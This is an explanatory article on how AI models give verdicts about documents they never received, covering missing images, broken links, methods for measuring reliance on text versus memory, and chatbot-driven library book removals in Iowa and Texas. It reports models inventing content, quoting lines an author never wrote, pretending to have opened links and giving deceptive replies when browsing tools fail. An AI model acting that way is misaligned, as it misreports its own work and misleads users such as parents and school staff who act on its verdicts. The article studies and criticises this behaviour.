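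Models may judge documents they have not been shown because they can often do well in training without looking at the images that accompany questions. When researchers removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy because the questions contained so many clues. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training on such questions teaches a model to rely on the words and ignore the image.

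GPT-5.1 also scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. The researchers take this as a sign that the model works differently when it treats the image as present. But the guessing prompt also asked for reasons, so its wording may account for part of the drop.

What a model invents also depends on the setting. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Its answers leaned towards disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the common diagnoses. People rarely write about a mole unless something might be wrong with it, and the model may have learned that association. Similarly, a model could be more likely to invent objectionable content when a parent asks whether a book is suitable.

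Models still had this problem in September 2026. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested ten models that handle both images and text, including two leading commercial ones, with one of the two inputs missing. Restoring the missing input changed a median of up to 70.1% of answers, depending on the task, but the models rarely predicted that it would. When they did warn that the input was insufficient, they were often right.

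Language models have written reviews of papers with no content in them, so the failure isn't confined to missing pictures. Still, a missing manuscript might be easier to notice than a missing picture, and Asadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to systems that combine images and text.

### Unopened links and searches that stop at a description

A model given a web address has only the address until a browsing tool fetches the page. Some chats have no such tool, and some websites block it. But the address often contains the page's title, which gives the model something to write about.

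In *Diabolus Ex Machina* (2025), the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to link to in a letter to a literary agent. ChatGPT quoted lines she had not written and responded to broken links as though it had opened them. This one conversation doesn't establish how common the failure was, or whether a browsing tool failed or never ran. Guinzburg could catch the false quotations because she had written the essays, an advantage that a parent asking about an unfamiliar novel would not have.

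In OpenAI's GPT-5 tests, o3 gave deceptive replies in 61% of tasks with broken browsing tools, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%. As with the missing images, OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar cases by disabling its tools or making them return error codes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test on more recent models. Each task would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol, but the older Luna model failed only about three times as often as the newer one.

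These ratios show a large improvement but not how often a model still fails, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so ordinary users may see fewer failures. But a missing search tool is probably easier to detect than a page that loads with half its text cut off.

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also said that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. By that standard, a missing manuscript clearly calls for a question. But this is the company's description of its own product, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often Astra asks.

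A search can also succeed without giving the model the document. Search tools typically return a list of titles and addresses with a short extract from each page. The model may answer from the extracts alone, or open some of the pages and find that they only discuss the document. In both cases, the model has a secondhand description of the document in its context window, and its reply can still include working links.

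Web search results vary with the type of document. For a novel still in copyright, a tool that opens every result will mostly find reviews, shop listings and perhaps a sample chapter. Research papers often have a free abstract but require a subscription for the full text. A private contract usually isn't online, so the search returns templates and articles about similar agreements.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search produces no confident answer, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards the model for making one up. With a contested book, the search may produce a confident but wrong answer because several pages repeat the same mistake. To know what a verdict is based on, a user has to check which pages the tool opened and whether any contained the document itself.

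## How can one tell whether a verdict came from the text or from memory?

Researchers can seldom tell from a single reply whether the model relied on the document or on its training, so they change what they give the model and compare the answers. The simplest change is to remove the text. If a model answers questions about a novel almost as well without the text, a high score with the text is weak evidence that the model used it.

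### Asking again with the text removed

To set a closed-book baseline, a tester gives the model a document and a set of questions, and records the share of correct answers. The tester then asks the same model the same questions without the document, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The difference is the *text gain*:

text gain = open-book accuracy − closed-book accuracy

A model that gets 90% right from memory can gain at most 10 points, whereas one that gets 10% right can gain 90. The normalized form allows for this by dividing by the room left for improvement, with accuracies written as fractions of 1:

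normalized text gain = (open-book − closed-book) / (1 − closed-book)

A value of 0.3 means that the text closed 30% of the gap between the model's score from memory and a perfect score.

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of score for models that are now long out of date. The test has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels. Literature students who knew the books wrote most of the questions. Each question has a four-option multiple-choice version and a short free-answer version.

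| Model and type of question | Closed-book | Open-book | Text gain | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, multiple choice | 60.94% | 71.80% | 10.86 points | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, free answer | 34.30% | 46.88% | 12.58 points | 0.19 |
| Claude 2.1, multiple choice | 51.77% | 66.84% | 15.07 points | 0.31 |
| Claude 2.1, free answer | 22.36% | 46.04% | 23.68 points | 0.30 |

Each gain in the table is the difference between the two scores. The drops that Wang and colleagues print beside their closed-book scores differ from these gains by up to three points.

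GPT-4 could have earned most of its 71.80% without the novels, but luck accounts for some of that. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks evenly among the four options for the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives

*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, GPT-4 could answer 48% of the questions from memory and 62% with the text, while Claude 2.1 could answer 36% and 56%. The gain from having the text rises to 14 percentage points for GPT-4 and 20 for Claude 2.1. The normalized gain stays the same because the correction increases the gain and the room for improvement by the same factor. Lucky guesses probably still raise the scores somewhat, since a model can often rule out an implausible option, and GPT-4 itself wrote the wrong options in this test. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when a model must write its own answer, and GPT-4 still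 got about a third of those answers right without the books.

Open-book scores, and therefore the text gain, depend on the model's ability to use a long text as well as on what the text contains. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens and GPT-4's window held 128,000, so the researchers cut off the ends of books that did not fit. GPT-4 got 53.64% of free answers right when the evidence was in the first 100,000 tokens, and 32.01% when it came later. The second figure is about the same as its closed-book average, so the text may have added little for the later parts of long books, although those questions may also have been harder.

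Dividing by 1 − closed-book also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measures the ceiling instead. Xia gives the same model only the passages that contain the evidence, and uses that score in place of 1:

recovered share = (score with the full text − score with no text) / (score with the key passages − score with no text)

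Two models might both gain 30 points from a full document. If the key passages alone would have gained one of them 40 points and the other 80, the first recovered 75% of the possible gain and the second 37.5%. This ratio is meaningless when the key passages don't improve on the model's memory, and it can exceed 1 when the full text contains helpful material that the annotators left out. Xia tested five open-weight models and found that, on synthetic documents, they recovered less when the evidence was in a long input than when they received it alone. The possible gain would be hard to measure for a verdict on a whole book, because a few key passages can't prove, for example, that a novel has no suicide attempt.

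The wording of the closed-book request also matters. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, told models to abstain unless they could determine the answer with confidence. A tester who asks for a best guess will get a higher closed-book score from the same model, and so a smaller gain from adding the text. The choice of material matters even more. When *From Crawled to Published* (2025) removed the documents from several tests, accuracy fell to almost nothing on two of them, LOONG and BrowseComp+, but on a third, KILT, the model still gave most of its correct answers.

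Text gain is also an average over many questions. If a model gives the same correct answer with and without the text, the comparison doesn't show whether it used the text or its memory when it had both. A poor closed-book score doesn't rule out memory either. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, point out that a model may fail without a book but still benefit from having trained on it when given the text. The book-extraction results make this plausible, since Llama 3.1 70B could complete far more of *Beloved* when it received longer openings. A whole novel is the longest possible opening, and anything the model recalls after receiving it counts towards the text gain.

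### Using texts the model has not trained on

A surer way to exclude memory is to test the model on something written after its training ended. Karpinska and colleagues did this with NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Sixty-three of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics. Readers of the books wrote each pair, which has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. The model receives the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly.

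One pair of claims concerns *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. The true claim is that a character named Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can. Someone who has read the book knows that the "key" is really a cure for a poison and opens no portal, but a person who knew only the genre would probably expect a skilled character to solve the puzzle.

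Scoring claims in pairs, one true and one false, makes guessing less effective. A model that labels every claim "true" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs, while random labels get 25% of the pairs. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, labelled about 77% of single claims correctly but only 55.8% of pairs. None of the open-weight models scored above 25% on pairs. For some pairs, GPT-4o labelled both claims true or both false, even though the same part of the book settles them. Human readers got about 97% of single claims right in a check on six of the books.

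Later scores for small models are a little better. *CLIPPER* (2025) trained models on artificial claims about other books, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoCha from 24.1% to 32.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 16.5% to 32.2%. Neither result indicates how the leading models of late 2026 would do, because they have larger context windows and have probably improved a great deal.

Newer models may also have trained on the books. A novel from 2024 was new to GPT-4o, but by 2026 its reviews, fan pages and perhaps its full text will have reached the training data. Karpinska and colleagues therefore planned to keep adding new books, and they kept most of the claims private so that developers could not train on them. Even a new book can overlap with old ones. *House of Flame and Shadow*, one of the novels in the set, is the third in a series, so a model could know its characters from the first two.

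General knowledge helps too. The six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, where general knowledge is less useful because the worlds are invented. The speculative books were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

Unpublished texts avoid most of these problems. A company could test a model on its own contracts, or a publisher could test one on manuscripts it has not yet released. But other researchers can't check the results, and even a new contract contains standard clauses that a model can predict without seeing them.

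### Altering names or facts

Testers can disguise a well-known book by renaming its characters and places, but models often still recognize it. ∞Bench, a set of tests with long inputs, swaps the main names in its novels, but Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could recognize the original novel from excerpts and identify which names had changed. The plot and style remain, and for a famous book they are enough to identify it. Renaming can also damage the text if a pun or a family relationship depends on a name.

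Changing a fact gives clearer evidence about a single answer. If a tester changes Tess's age from thirteen to eleven throughout *The Ferry at Low Water*, a model that replies "eleven" must have taken it from the text, and one that replies "thirteen" probably remembered it. But the test only shows which source the model follows when text and memory conflict, not what it does with an ordinary copy of the book, where they agree. It also works best for small facts, because deleting something like the grandfather's suicide attempt would mean rewriting every later scene that refers to it.

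*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) anonymizes names in the training data instead of in the test. The small models trained this way were meant to learn language but few facts about particular people or places. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% without any supporting passage, and its counterpart trained on anonymized text scored 3.8%. When a model trained on anonymized text answers correctly from a passage, it is unlikely to be relying on memory. The method requires training a new model, so it can't show what an existing chatbot relied on.

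### Measuring how much the text explains the answer

The methods so far compare different answers. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, start from one finished answer and measure how predictable its words are with the text and without it. For each word they divide 1 by its probability, so a word with a one-in-200 chance gets a value of 200. They leave out words such as "the" and "and", along with words that already appear in the question. The average of the remaining values is *P*_C when the text (the context) is present and *P*_E when it is empty. The score is then

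*r* = log(*P*_E / *P*_C)

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−*r*)) − 1

With natural logarithms, the score equals (*P*_E − *P*_C) / (*P*_E + *P*_C), so it always lies between −1 and 1. A score near 1 means the text made the answer much more predictable. A score around or below zero means the text didn't help.

In the researchers' example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. Without any text, the three words that count have an average value of about 3,978. With a sentence about a scientist who designs proteins, the average falls to about 186, which gives

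(3,978 − 186) / (3,978 + 186) ≈ 0.91

When the model is given a sentence about a footballer of the same name, the score falls below −0.9, because the answer becomes even less likely than with no text.

Vankov and colleagues tested the measure on answers that ChatGPT had written with or without a Wikipedia passage. An answer written with the passage scored higher than one written without it about 92% of the time. In a harder test, they had GPT-4o write 657 questions about biomedical abstracts, then deleted the two sentences each question depended on. The average score fell from 0.95 to 0.27, even though the rest of the abstract remained. The measure can therefore detect when a text on the right subject lacks one crucial passage, as when a copy of *The Ferry at Low Water* is missing chapter 31.

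The score doesn't establish where an answer came from. The researchers calculated it with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, although other models had written the answers. A high score shows that the text makes the answer more likely. A model could have recalled Tess's age from a review, and the answer would still score well because the novel gives the same age. The score can also drop towards zero when the model that wrote the answer took it from the page, because a scoring model that has memorized a famous book can predict the answer without the text.

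The measure also requires the scoring model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Its scale is uneven, so a score of 0.8 does not mean twice the influence of 0.4. It should work better on the reasons for a verdict than on the verdict itself, because a verdict such as "Suitable for most twelve-year-olds" is a predictable phrase with or without a novel, whereas a reason such as "the grandfather tries to drown himself in chapter 31" is not.

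An ordinary user can make a cruder check by asking for quotations and looking them up. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026) examined the quoted evidence in 104 answers about literature from each of several systems. The evidence was entirely word for word in 53 answers from a model that had the text in its context window, and in none from the closed-book model. About half of the answers written with the text therefore failed the check, so a failure doesn't prove that the text was missing. Passing is weaker evidence for famous books, because models can recite well-known lines from memory. A genuine quotation may also be barely relevant to the conclusion. Karpinska and colleagues found errors in 17% to 66% of the explanations that came with correct labels, depending on the model.

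### From facts to verdicts

Measuring text gain requires an answer key, and there is none for whether a novel suits a twelve-year-old. A tester can still measure what influences the verdict by separately varying whether the model receives the document's name and whether it receives the text, which gives four conditions. Xia's protocol also has four conditions, but they differ only in how much evidence the model gets and how the model gets it, so they can't isolate the effect of a name.

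Suppose a tester asks a model to rate *The Ferry at Low Water* for twelve-year-olds from 0 (unsuitable) to 10 (ideal), 20 times in each condition. When both name and text are hidden, the request says only that the book is a novel for young readers. These average ratings are invented for illustration:

| | Text hidden | Text shown |
|---|---|---|
| Name hidden | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Name shown | 3.5 | 6.0 |

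The effect of the text is the average change from the left column to the right:

½ × [(7.0 − 6.5) + (6.0 − 3.5)] = +1.5

The effect of the name is the average change from the top row to the bottom:

½ × [(3.5 − 6.5) + (6.0 − 7.0)] = −2.0

The name effect is more informative when measured separately with and without the text than when averaged. Without the text, the title lowers the rating by 3 points, presumably because the model has learned the false claim about sexual content. With the whole novel in the context window, the title still lowers it by 1 point. Since the book itself doesn't change, that point must come from what the model associates with the name. A parent who had supplied the full text would have no reason to suspect that the title had affected the rating.

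Some of these differences could be chance, because a model's ratings vary from one reply to the next. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings each has a standard error of about 0.47. The 3-point drop is far too large to be chance. The 1-point drop is about two standard errors, and more replies would help show whether it is real. The half-point difference in the top row could easily be noise.

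That half-point also shows why one book isn't enough. The model's default rating for an unnamed children's novel happens to be close to its rating for this one, so the text appears to have little effect. Across fifty books, the default would stay near 6.5, while ratings based on the texts should spread out, with some books at 2 and others at 9. A tester could also give the model two versions of the same novel, one with a much more graphic chapter 31, and see whether the rating changes.

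Hiding the name is difficult because the title and author also appear on the copyright page and at the top of each page, and a model may recognize a famous book from its first paragraph. The name would then affect the "name hidden" ratings too, and its measured effect would be too small. Asking the model afterwards to identify the book catches some of these cases. The tester should also record how often the model declines to give a rating. Declining is the right response when the model has neither a name nor a text, and averaging only the replies that contain a number would make the model appear to give ratings more often than it does.

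The same design would work for a paper without its title and authors, or a contract with the parties' names replaced. It measures how much the name influences the verdict, not whether the verdict is good, since a model can rely entirely on the text and still judge badly. It can also miss a model's reliance on memory, because removing the name may not change the verdict if what the model remembers about a book agrees with the text.

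### How contamination misleads in both directions

Contamination makes models look like better readers than they are. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this with small models whose training data is public, so the researchers could check whether each question's answer appeared in it. The models did much better when given a passage containing the answer, but even then they were consistently more accurate on questions whose answers were also in the training data. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since questions about facts that appear often on the web may also be easier.

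A good result on classic novels is therefore hard to interpret. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models one of seven famous novels, such as *Frankenstein*, and a passage of criticism with a quotation removed, then asked them to find the missing quotation. On 40 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% right, ahead of a human expert at 55.0% and GPT-4o at 22.5%. Its lead over the expert was three quotations. The gap between the two models is much larger and suggests real progress in reading, but memory may have contributed. The researchers flagged quotations that GPT-4 could supply without the novel but did not automatically exclude them.

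The opposite mistake is to trust recall because it does well on a test. Wang and colleagues chose well-known novels, so GPT-4's score of 60.94% without the text applies to books of that kind. Suppose a test has 90 questions about famous novels and 10 about obscure ones. A model that answers 63 of the first group correctly and none of the second scores 63%. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model can usually do without the book, even though it got every question about obscure novels wrong. Separate scores for famous and obscure works would reveal the problem, as they did in the test of missing character names.

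Removing contaminated questions creates a different distortion. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 11,584 questions about 103 novels from encyclopedia entries and passages of the books. They dropped every question that any of four leading models could answer without the novel. This closed-book filter accounted for most of the losses, and 1,124 questions remained after it and other checks. The best closed-book score on the final set was 11.7%, which Du and colleagues take to confirm that a high score requires real comprehension.

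The 11.7% is low partly because the researchers had removed the questions that models could answer from memory. This filter makes the test a better measure of reading, but anyone who wants to know how much models recall about novels needs the score from before the filter. *RECON* warns that its own closed-book scores are low partly for the same reason, since 190 of its 1,604 questions were removed in a similar way.

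## What has happened when library books were judged without their text?

American school districts have removed library books after a chatbot, given only their titles, answered a question about them. In the best-documented case, three of the 19 books it flagged did not contain what the law prohibited. The maker of a later commercial tool said the tool compared titles with online commentary and lists of bans and did not search the books. Other tools process the whole book but mostly look for objectionable passages, while some legal tests apply to the work as a whole.

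### Mason City, Iowa, 2023

In May 2023 Iowa's governor signed Senate File 496, which requires school library material to be "age-appropriate" and excludes any with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The law took effect on July 1, and from January 2024 an employee who knowingly broke it could face a disciplinary hearing. According to *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023), Mason City's school superintendent, Pat Hamilton, said the district had never banned a book and had no guidance from the state.

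Mason City has about 3,500 students, nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom collections. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent and a former English teacher, later described the district's method in a *New York Times* essay. Staff combined several lists of commonly challenged books, removed those challenged for reasons other than sexual content, and kept the titles the school libraries owned. According to Sato's *An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT to decide which books to ban*, the lists came from sources such as news articles and Wikipedia, and about 50 titles remained. Exman asked ChatGPT once about each book: "Does [title] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?"

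The question used a phrase from the law but left out the Iowa Code's definition of "sex act", so ChatGPT had to supply both the contents of the book and the meaning of the term. It answered yes for 19 titles, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale*, *The Kite Runner* and *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's non-fiction account of a Texas high-school football team. Exman writes that ChatGPT qualified every yes with a "but" about the scene's literary value or context, although the law made no allowance for either.

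The district announced the 19 removals in August, before staff had finished checking the books. Exman told Popular Science (*School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*) that the district wanted "a defensible process" and had more important things to do than protect children from books. A teacher-librarian reviewed the list and found nothing surprising on it. Staff then looked for the actual passages. Exman said in The Inquirer (*Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash*, 2023) that they used review sites such as Book Looks and Common Sense Media for 13 of the 19 books. For the other six, staff either used detailed summaries to find the relevant chapters or read the whole book.

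Staff put back Sherman Alexie's *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, Lois Duncan's thriller *Killing Mr. Griffin*, and *Friday Night Lights* because, as Exman writes, "A.I. was wrong" about them. The other 16 stayed out. If the review sites confirmed 13 of those 16, all three mistakes were among the six books that staff had to examine themselves, and ChatGPT was wrong about half of the six. The librarian had looked at the list without catching any of these errors, which suggests that an experienced person can also misjudge a book from its title.

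Exman argues that the district used AI to keep books, since more than 30 questionable titles stayed on the shelves. The comparison with other districts supports this. Some Iowa administrators told teachers to remove any book they hadn't read or couldn't fully remember, and a former student of Exman's emptied three of five classroom shelves. But the district's accounts mention checks only on the books that got a yes, so they don't show how well ChatGPT sorted the whole list:

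- If every "no" was right, 16 of about 50 titles contained a sex act. Nineteen titles drawn at random would have included about six of them, so ChatGPT did far better than chance.
- If every "no" was wrong, 47 of the 50 contained one. A random draw of 19 would have included about 18, slightly more than ChatGPT's 16.

A wrong "no" would also have exposed a teacher to the penalties the district was trying to prevent.

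Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed its own policy of having a committee review challenged books. Hamilton replied that a committee couldn't help, because the state "doesn't care about the educational value of these books". A committee that read the books would have found the three errors, and the district did not risk penalties until January. But it could not lawfully have kept *Beloved* on its merits. Iowa's removals did not depend on chatbots. The ACLU of Iowa, which sued over the law and won a temporary block, cites a newspaper's count of nearly 3,400 books removed across the state, although more than half of the districts removed none.

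### Asking about the same books again

Popular Science gave ChatGPT the 19 titles in a single request and asked whether any contained "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT classed four as having explicit or sexual content, six as having mature themes that weren't necessarily explicit, and the remaining nine as having little or no explicit sexual content.

The two sets of answers are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. Both could be partly right, because a novel can describe a sex act, which is what the district asked about, without being explicit. The two replies about *The Kite Runner* are harder to reconcile. In one, ChatGPT said that the novel had little to no explicit sexual content, and in the other that it contained a description of a sexual assault. A district might have kept the book after receiving only the first reply but would have removed it after receiving only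 the second.

*Friday Night Lights* allows a cleaner comparison. For The Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to ban Buzz Bissinger’s ‘Friday Night Lights’*, a reporter asked ChatGPT whether the book depicted or described a sexual act, and the answer was no. The district's screenshots showed that it got a yes to what the newspaper calls the same prompt. Bissinger, who says the book depicts no sexual acts, also asked ChatGPT and got a favourable answer.

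Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so their answers about a book they only partly remember can change from one query to the next. If a model would answer yes to a question 60% of the time and no otherwise, a single query would not reveal this. Five separate queries would all agree only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), so asking five times would usually expose the inconsistency with little extra effort. Even if all five answers agreed, they could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same false association every time.

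Nobody has shown why the model wrongly answered yes. The book was on the district's list because people had challenged it over sexual content, and Yu and colleagues later found that models exaggerate the sexual content of challenged books. The model may also have confused the book with the film or television series of the same title. The programmer Simon Willison asked at the time how models that hadn't seen a book's full text could give a useful answer. They sometimes can, because reviews can correctly report that a novel contains a rape. But reviews seldom establish that a book doesn't contain something, and a model may answer anyway because the title is familiar.

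### Screening by reputation in Texas

In 2025, Texas passed a broader law, Senate Bill 13 (SB 13), which requires school boards to approve library purchases, gives the public 30 days to review new books and bars "harmful", "indecent" or "profane" material. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill's author says that sexually explicit books remained a problem in school libraries and that the bill would bring more structure and transparency to the standards. The law gave districts a great deal of checking to do.

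Several Texas schools have used AI to screen library books. In Pearland, near Houston, ChatGPT flagged 57 books as possible violations, according to an extract from the *Austin American-Statesman* in beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*. They included a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies*, several books about serial killers and a handful with "queer" in the title. The last group suggests that titles influenced the result, although it is unclear from the extract what ChatGPT was given. The school board reviewed the flagged books and approved some because the libraries already had copies.

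The school board in New Braunfels, northeast of San Antonio, went further. In October 2025 it closed the secondary school libraries while the district reviewed more than 195,000 books and other resources. The free-expression group PEN America reported later that month that the board had voted to reopen them after an outcry. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, the district's log lists more than 3,000 books for review with AI. By then the district had removed, restricted or moved to older grades about 1,500 books. High schools lost memoirs by Barack Obama, Bill Clinton and Muhammad Ali, and three titles by Jane Austen. A spokesperson said that both internal tools and outside vendors flag books for further evaluation, so the log doesn't show that AI caused any particular removal.

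One of the vendors is Bookmarked, a Texas company that works with at least 150 of the state's school districts and charges $2 to $3 per student a year. Its chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the software compared titles with online information, such as negative publicity on social media, and with lists of banned books from other districts, the campaign group Moms for Liberty and PEN America. He said the software did not search the books' content and the data rested partly on "hearsay" and opinion. When asked whether this would lead districts to remove the same books again and again, he shared the concern.

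This is a candid description of a search for what others have written about a book. Such a search is useful because a librarian may reasonably want to know which books are likely to draw a complaint. Wandler also stresses that the software only automates research and that educators make the decision. But staff make a mistake if they treat a flag for controversy as a finding about the book itself.

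Bookmarked's marketing made that mistake easy. The company claimed on its website that its AI could evaluate book content in seconds, the radio station US 105 reported. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* (2026) reports that emails New Braunfels released under a records request promised "AI content analysis". These statements are hard to reconcile with Wandler's account, unless "content" meant what other people had written about a book's content. The company also has a commercial interest in districts' worries about compliance. Wandler said that the lobbying firm Moak Casey owns a stake in Bookmarked, and public records show that Moak Casey has given money to the senator who authored SB 13.

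Bookmarked planned to release a version in August 2026 that would flag books by their content and also serve as a database of books that other districts had banned. Districts using it would therefore still see a book's reputation alongside its content. It is unclear whether this version was released.

### How one removal leads to another

In October 2026 PEN America reported that AI had recommended some books for removal because other places had banned them. Alaska Native News' *Led by Florida and Texas, US Book Bans Surge to Record 12,000* (2026) quotes its description of the result as "a snowball effect for frequently banned books". With *The Ferry at Low Water*, the invented novel that a parents' group wrongly listed for sexual content, the process could run like this:

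1. A district removes the novel because it is on the parents' list.
2. A newspaper reports the removal, and an organization that tracks bans adds it to a database.
3. A second district's software compares its catalogue with that database. Alternatively, a chatbot finds the newspaper report online or has learned the association in training. Either way, the title comes up as a risk.
4. The second district has thousands of titles to clear and faces trouble if it keeps the wrong one, so it removes the book without reading it.
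5. The database now shows two removals, and a third district's software finds a stronger warning than the second district's did.

When districts copy each other's decisions, the number of removals grows although nobody has learned anything more about the novel. Suppose a careful reviewer would wrongly condemn a harmless book one time in ten. If three districts review it independently, the chance that all three condemn it is one in a thousand, so three removals would be good evidence that the book is harmful. If the second and third districts copy the first, the chance is still one in ten. A record of removals looks the same in both cases unless it also shows who read the book.

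Mason City's method had the same weakness at an earlier stage. Because the district started from lists of challenged books, an unchallenged novel with a sex scene would never have reached ChatGPT, while *Friday Night Lights* did. Bookmarked uses lists from PEN America, which publishes them to expose and discourage book removals, but software can turn those lists into a reason for more removals.

The overall figures suggest that copying explains only part of the rise. Italie's Associated Press article *PEN America* (2026) reports that PEN America counted 11,982 bans of 7,370 works in the 2025–26 school year, or about 1.6 bans per work. More than 4,500 of the works, including *Jane Eyre*, were new to its records. Districts can't have copied those from PEN America's earlier lists, though they may have copied them from each other during the year. The most frequently banned title, Patricia McCormick's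 *Sold*, was removed 25 times. *Sold* was also among the 16 books that Mason City removed in 2023, but a novel about a girl sold into sexual slavery would attract challenges even without software.

Texas accounted for 8,193 of the bans, or about 68%, according to *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says* (Ardary, 2026). PEN America attributes the surge there to SB 13 and says that AI made the removals broader. It says the copying happened "in several cases", which doesn't show how common it was. PEN America's totals are larger than the American Library Association's because it counts temporary removals as well as permanent ones, while the association counts only permanent removals.

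Officials can also back a list made by AI. Serrano (2026), in *Dan Patrick*, reports that in August 2026 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, announced plans to lower the performance ratings of schools that break the law on library books. Patrick had a list of 2,266 titles from an activist organization. Eric Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, a post for the American Library Association, describes that list as primarily AI-generated. The announcement came after the 2025–26 school year, so it can't explain the removals PEN America counted. It could well affect the next count, because schools now have a reason to remove a listed book regardless of its contents.

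### Scanners that take the whole book

Some of the groups that challenge books now use software to process the text. BLOCKADE, a program with public code, sends a PDF or e-book file to a model from OpenAI or xAI to produce a report. 404 Media, in an article openly hostile to these groups, found that BLOCKADE's script contains about 300 words, each with a severity score that counts towards the book's overall rating. The script defines inappropriate content as "content offensive to conservative values" and includes an instruction to the model not to add any explanation.

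BLOCKADE has the book's text, which the Mason City question lacked, but its word scores are a crude measure of a novel. The four frank pages in which Tess's grandfather tries to drown himself might use none of the 300 words, while a novel about a girl recovering from a rape could use several of them on every page. The language model may correct for this, but without an explanation, parents and librarians can't tell whether it did. The computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn told 404 Media that asking for an explanation would be "super useful".

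The National Book Rating Index, whose earlier prompt sent ChatGPT to book-rating sites for summaries, sells a $5 service called NarraTrue that is advertised to scan a book and return word-for-word excerpts with page numbers. If the excerpts are accurate, this is an improvement, because anyone with the book can check them. A scan like this might have cleared *Friday Night Lights* in minutes. The challengers have also noticed that the models make mistakes. Brooke Stephens, who runs the affiliated site Rated Books, wrote that AI tends to apply Utah's law too broadly, and said that three people take part in each review.

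Whether excerpts are enough depends on the legal question. American courts once allowed prosecutors to condemn a book for isolated passages. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Roth v. United States* (1957), and in *Miller v. California* (1973) it set out the current test for obscenity. Under *Miller*, a work is obscene only if all of these hold:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work, "taken as a whole", appeals to a prurient (unhealthily sexual) interest;
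- it depicts sexual conduct defined by state law in a patently offensive way;
- "taken as a whole", it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Section 43.24 of the Texas Penal Code defines material harmful to minors by its "dominant theme taken as a whole". In SB 13, the Texas Legislature adopted this definition of "harmful material" and added a separate category, "indecent content", whose definition mentions offensiveness but not the work as a whole.

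| Rule | What it prohibits | Could one passage be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, Senate File 496 | Any description or visual depiction of a sex act | Yes |
| Texas, "harmful material" | A work whose dominant theme, taken as a whole, is prurient, patently offensive and without redeeming value for minors | No |
| Texas, "indecent content" | Patently offensive portrayals of sexual or excretory organs or activities | Apparently |
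| Utah, "bright-line" rule | Certain depictions of sexual conduct, whatever the book's literary merit | Yes |

A good excerpt can settle the question in Iowa or Utah. Deciding whether a book is "harmful material" in Texas requires weighing the excerpt against the rest of the book, including how the story treats the event and what comes of it. Excerpt files leave that context out, as do reviews that people compile by hand. Jessica Horton, who monitors challenges in a Utah school district, told 404 Media about successful appeals of decisions in which committees had relied on Rated Books reviews that took a book out of context.

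In November 2025 an elementary school librarian in New Braunfels wrote that staff had agreed to look for flagged material that was pervasive in "the book taken as a whole". Judging by the AI's comments, the librarian thought that Bookmarked flagged a book if it had "any content at all", and that it flagged more each time staff ran it, but added "I couldn't tell you for sure". If Wandler's account is right, the software didn't have the books' text and so couldn't have assessed them as a whole, but an experienced user could not tell from its comments whether it was working from a book's text or its reputation.

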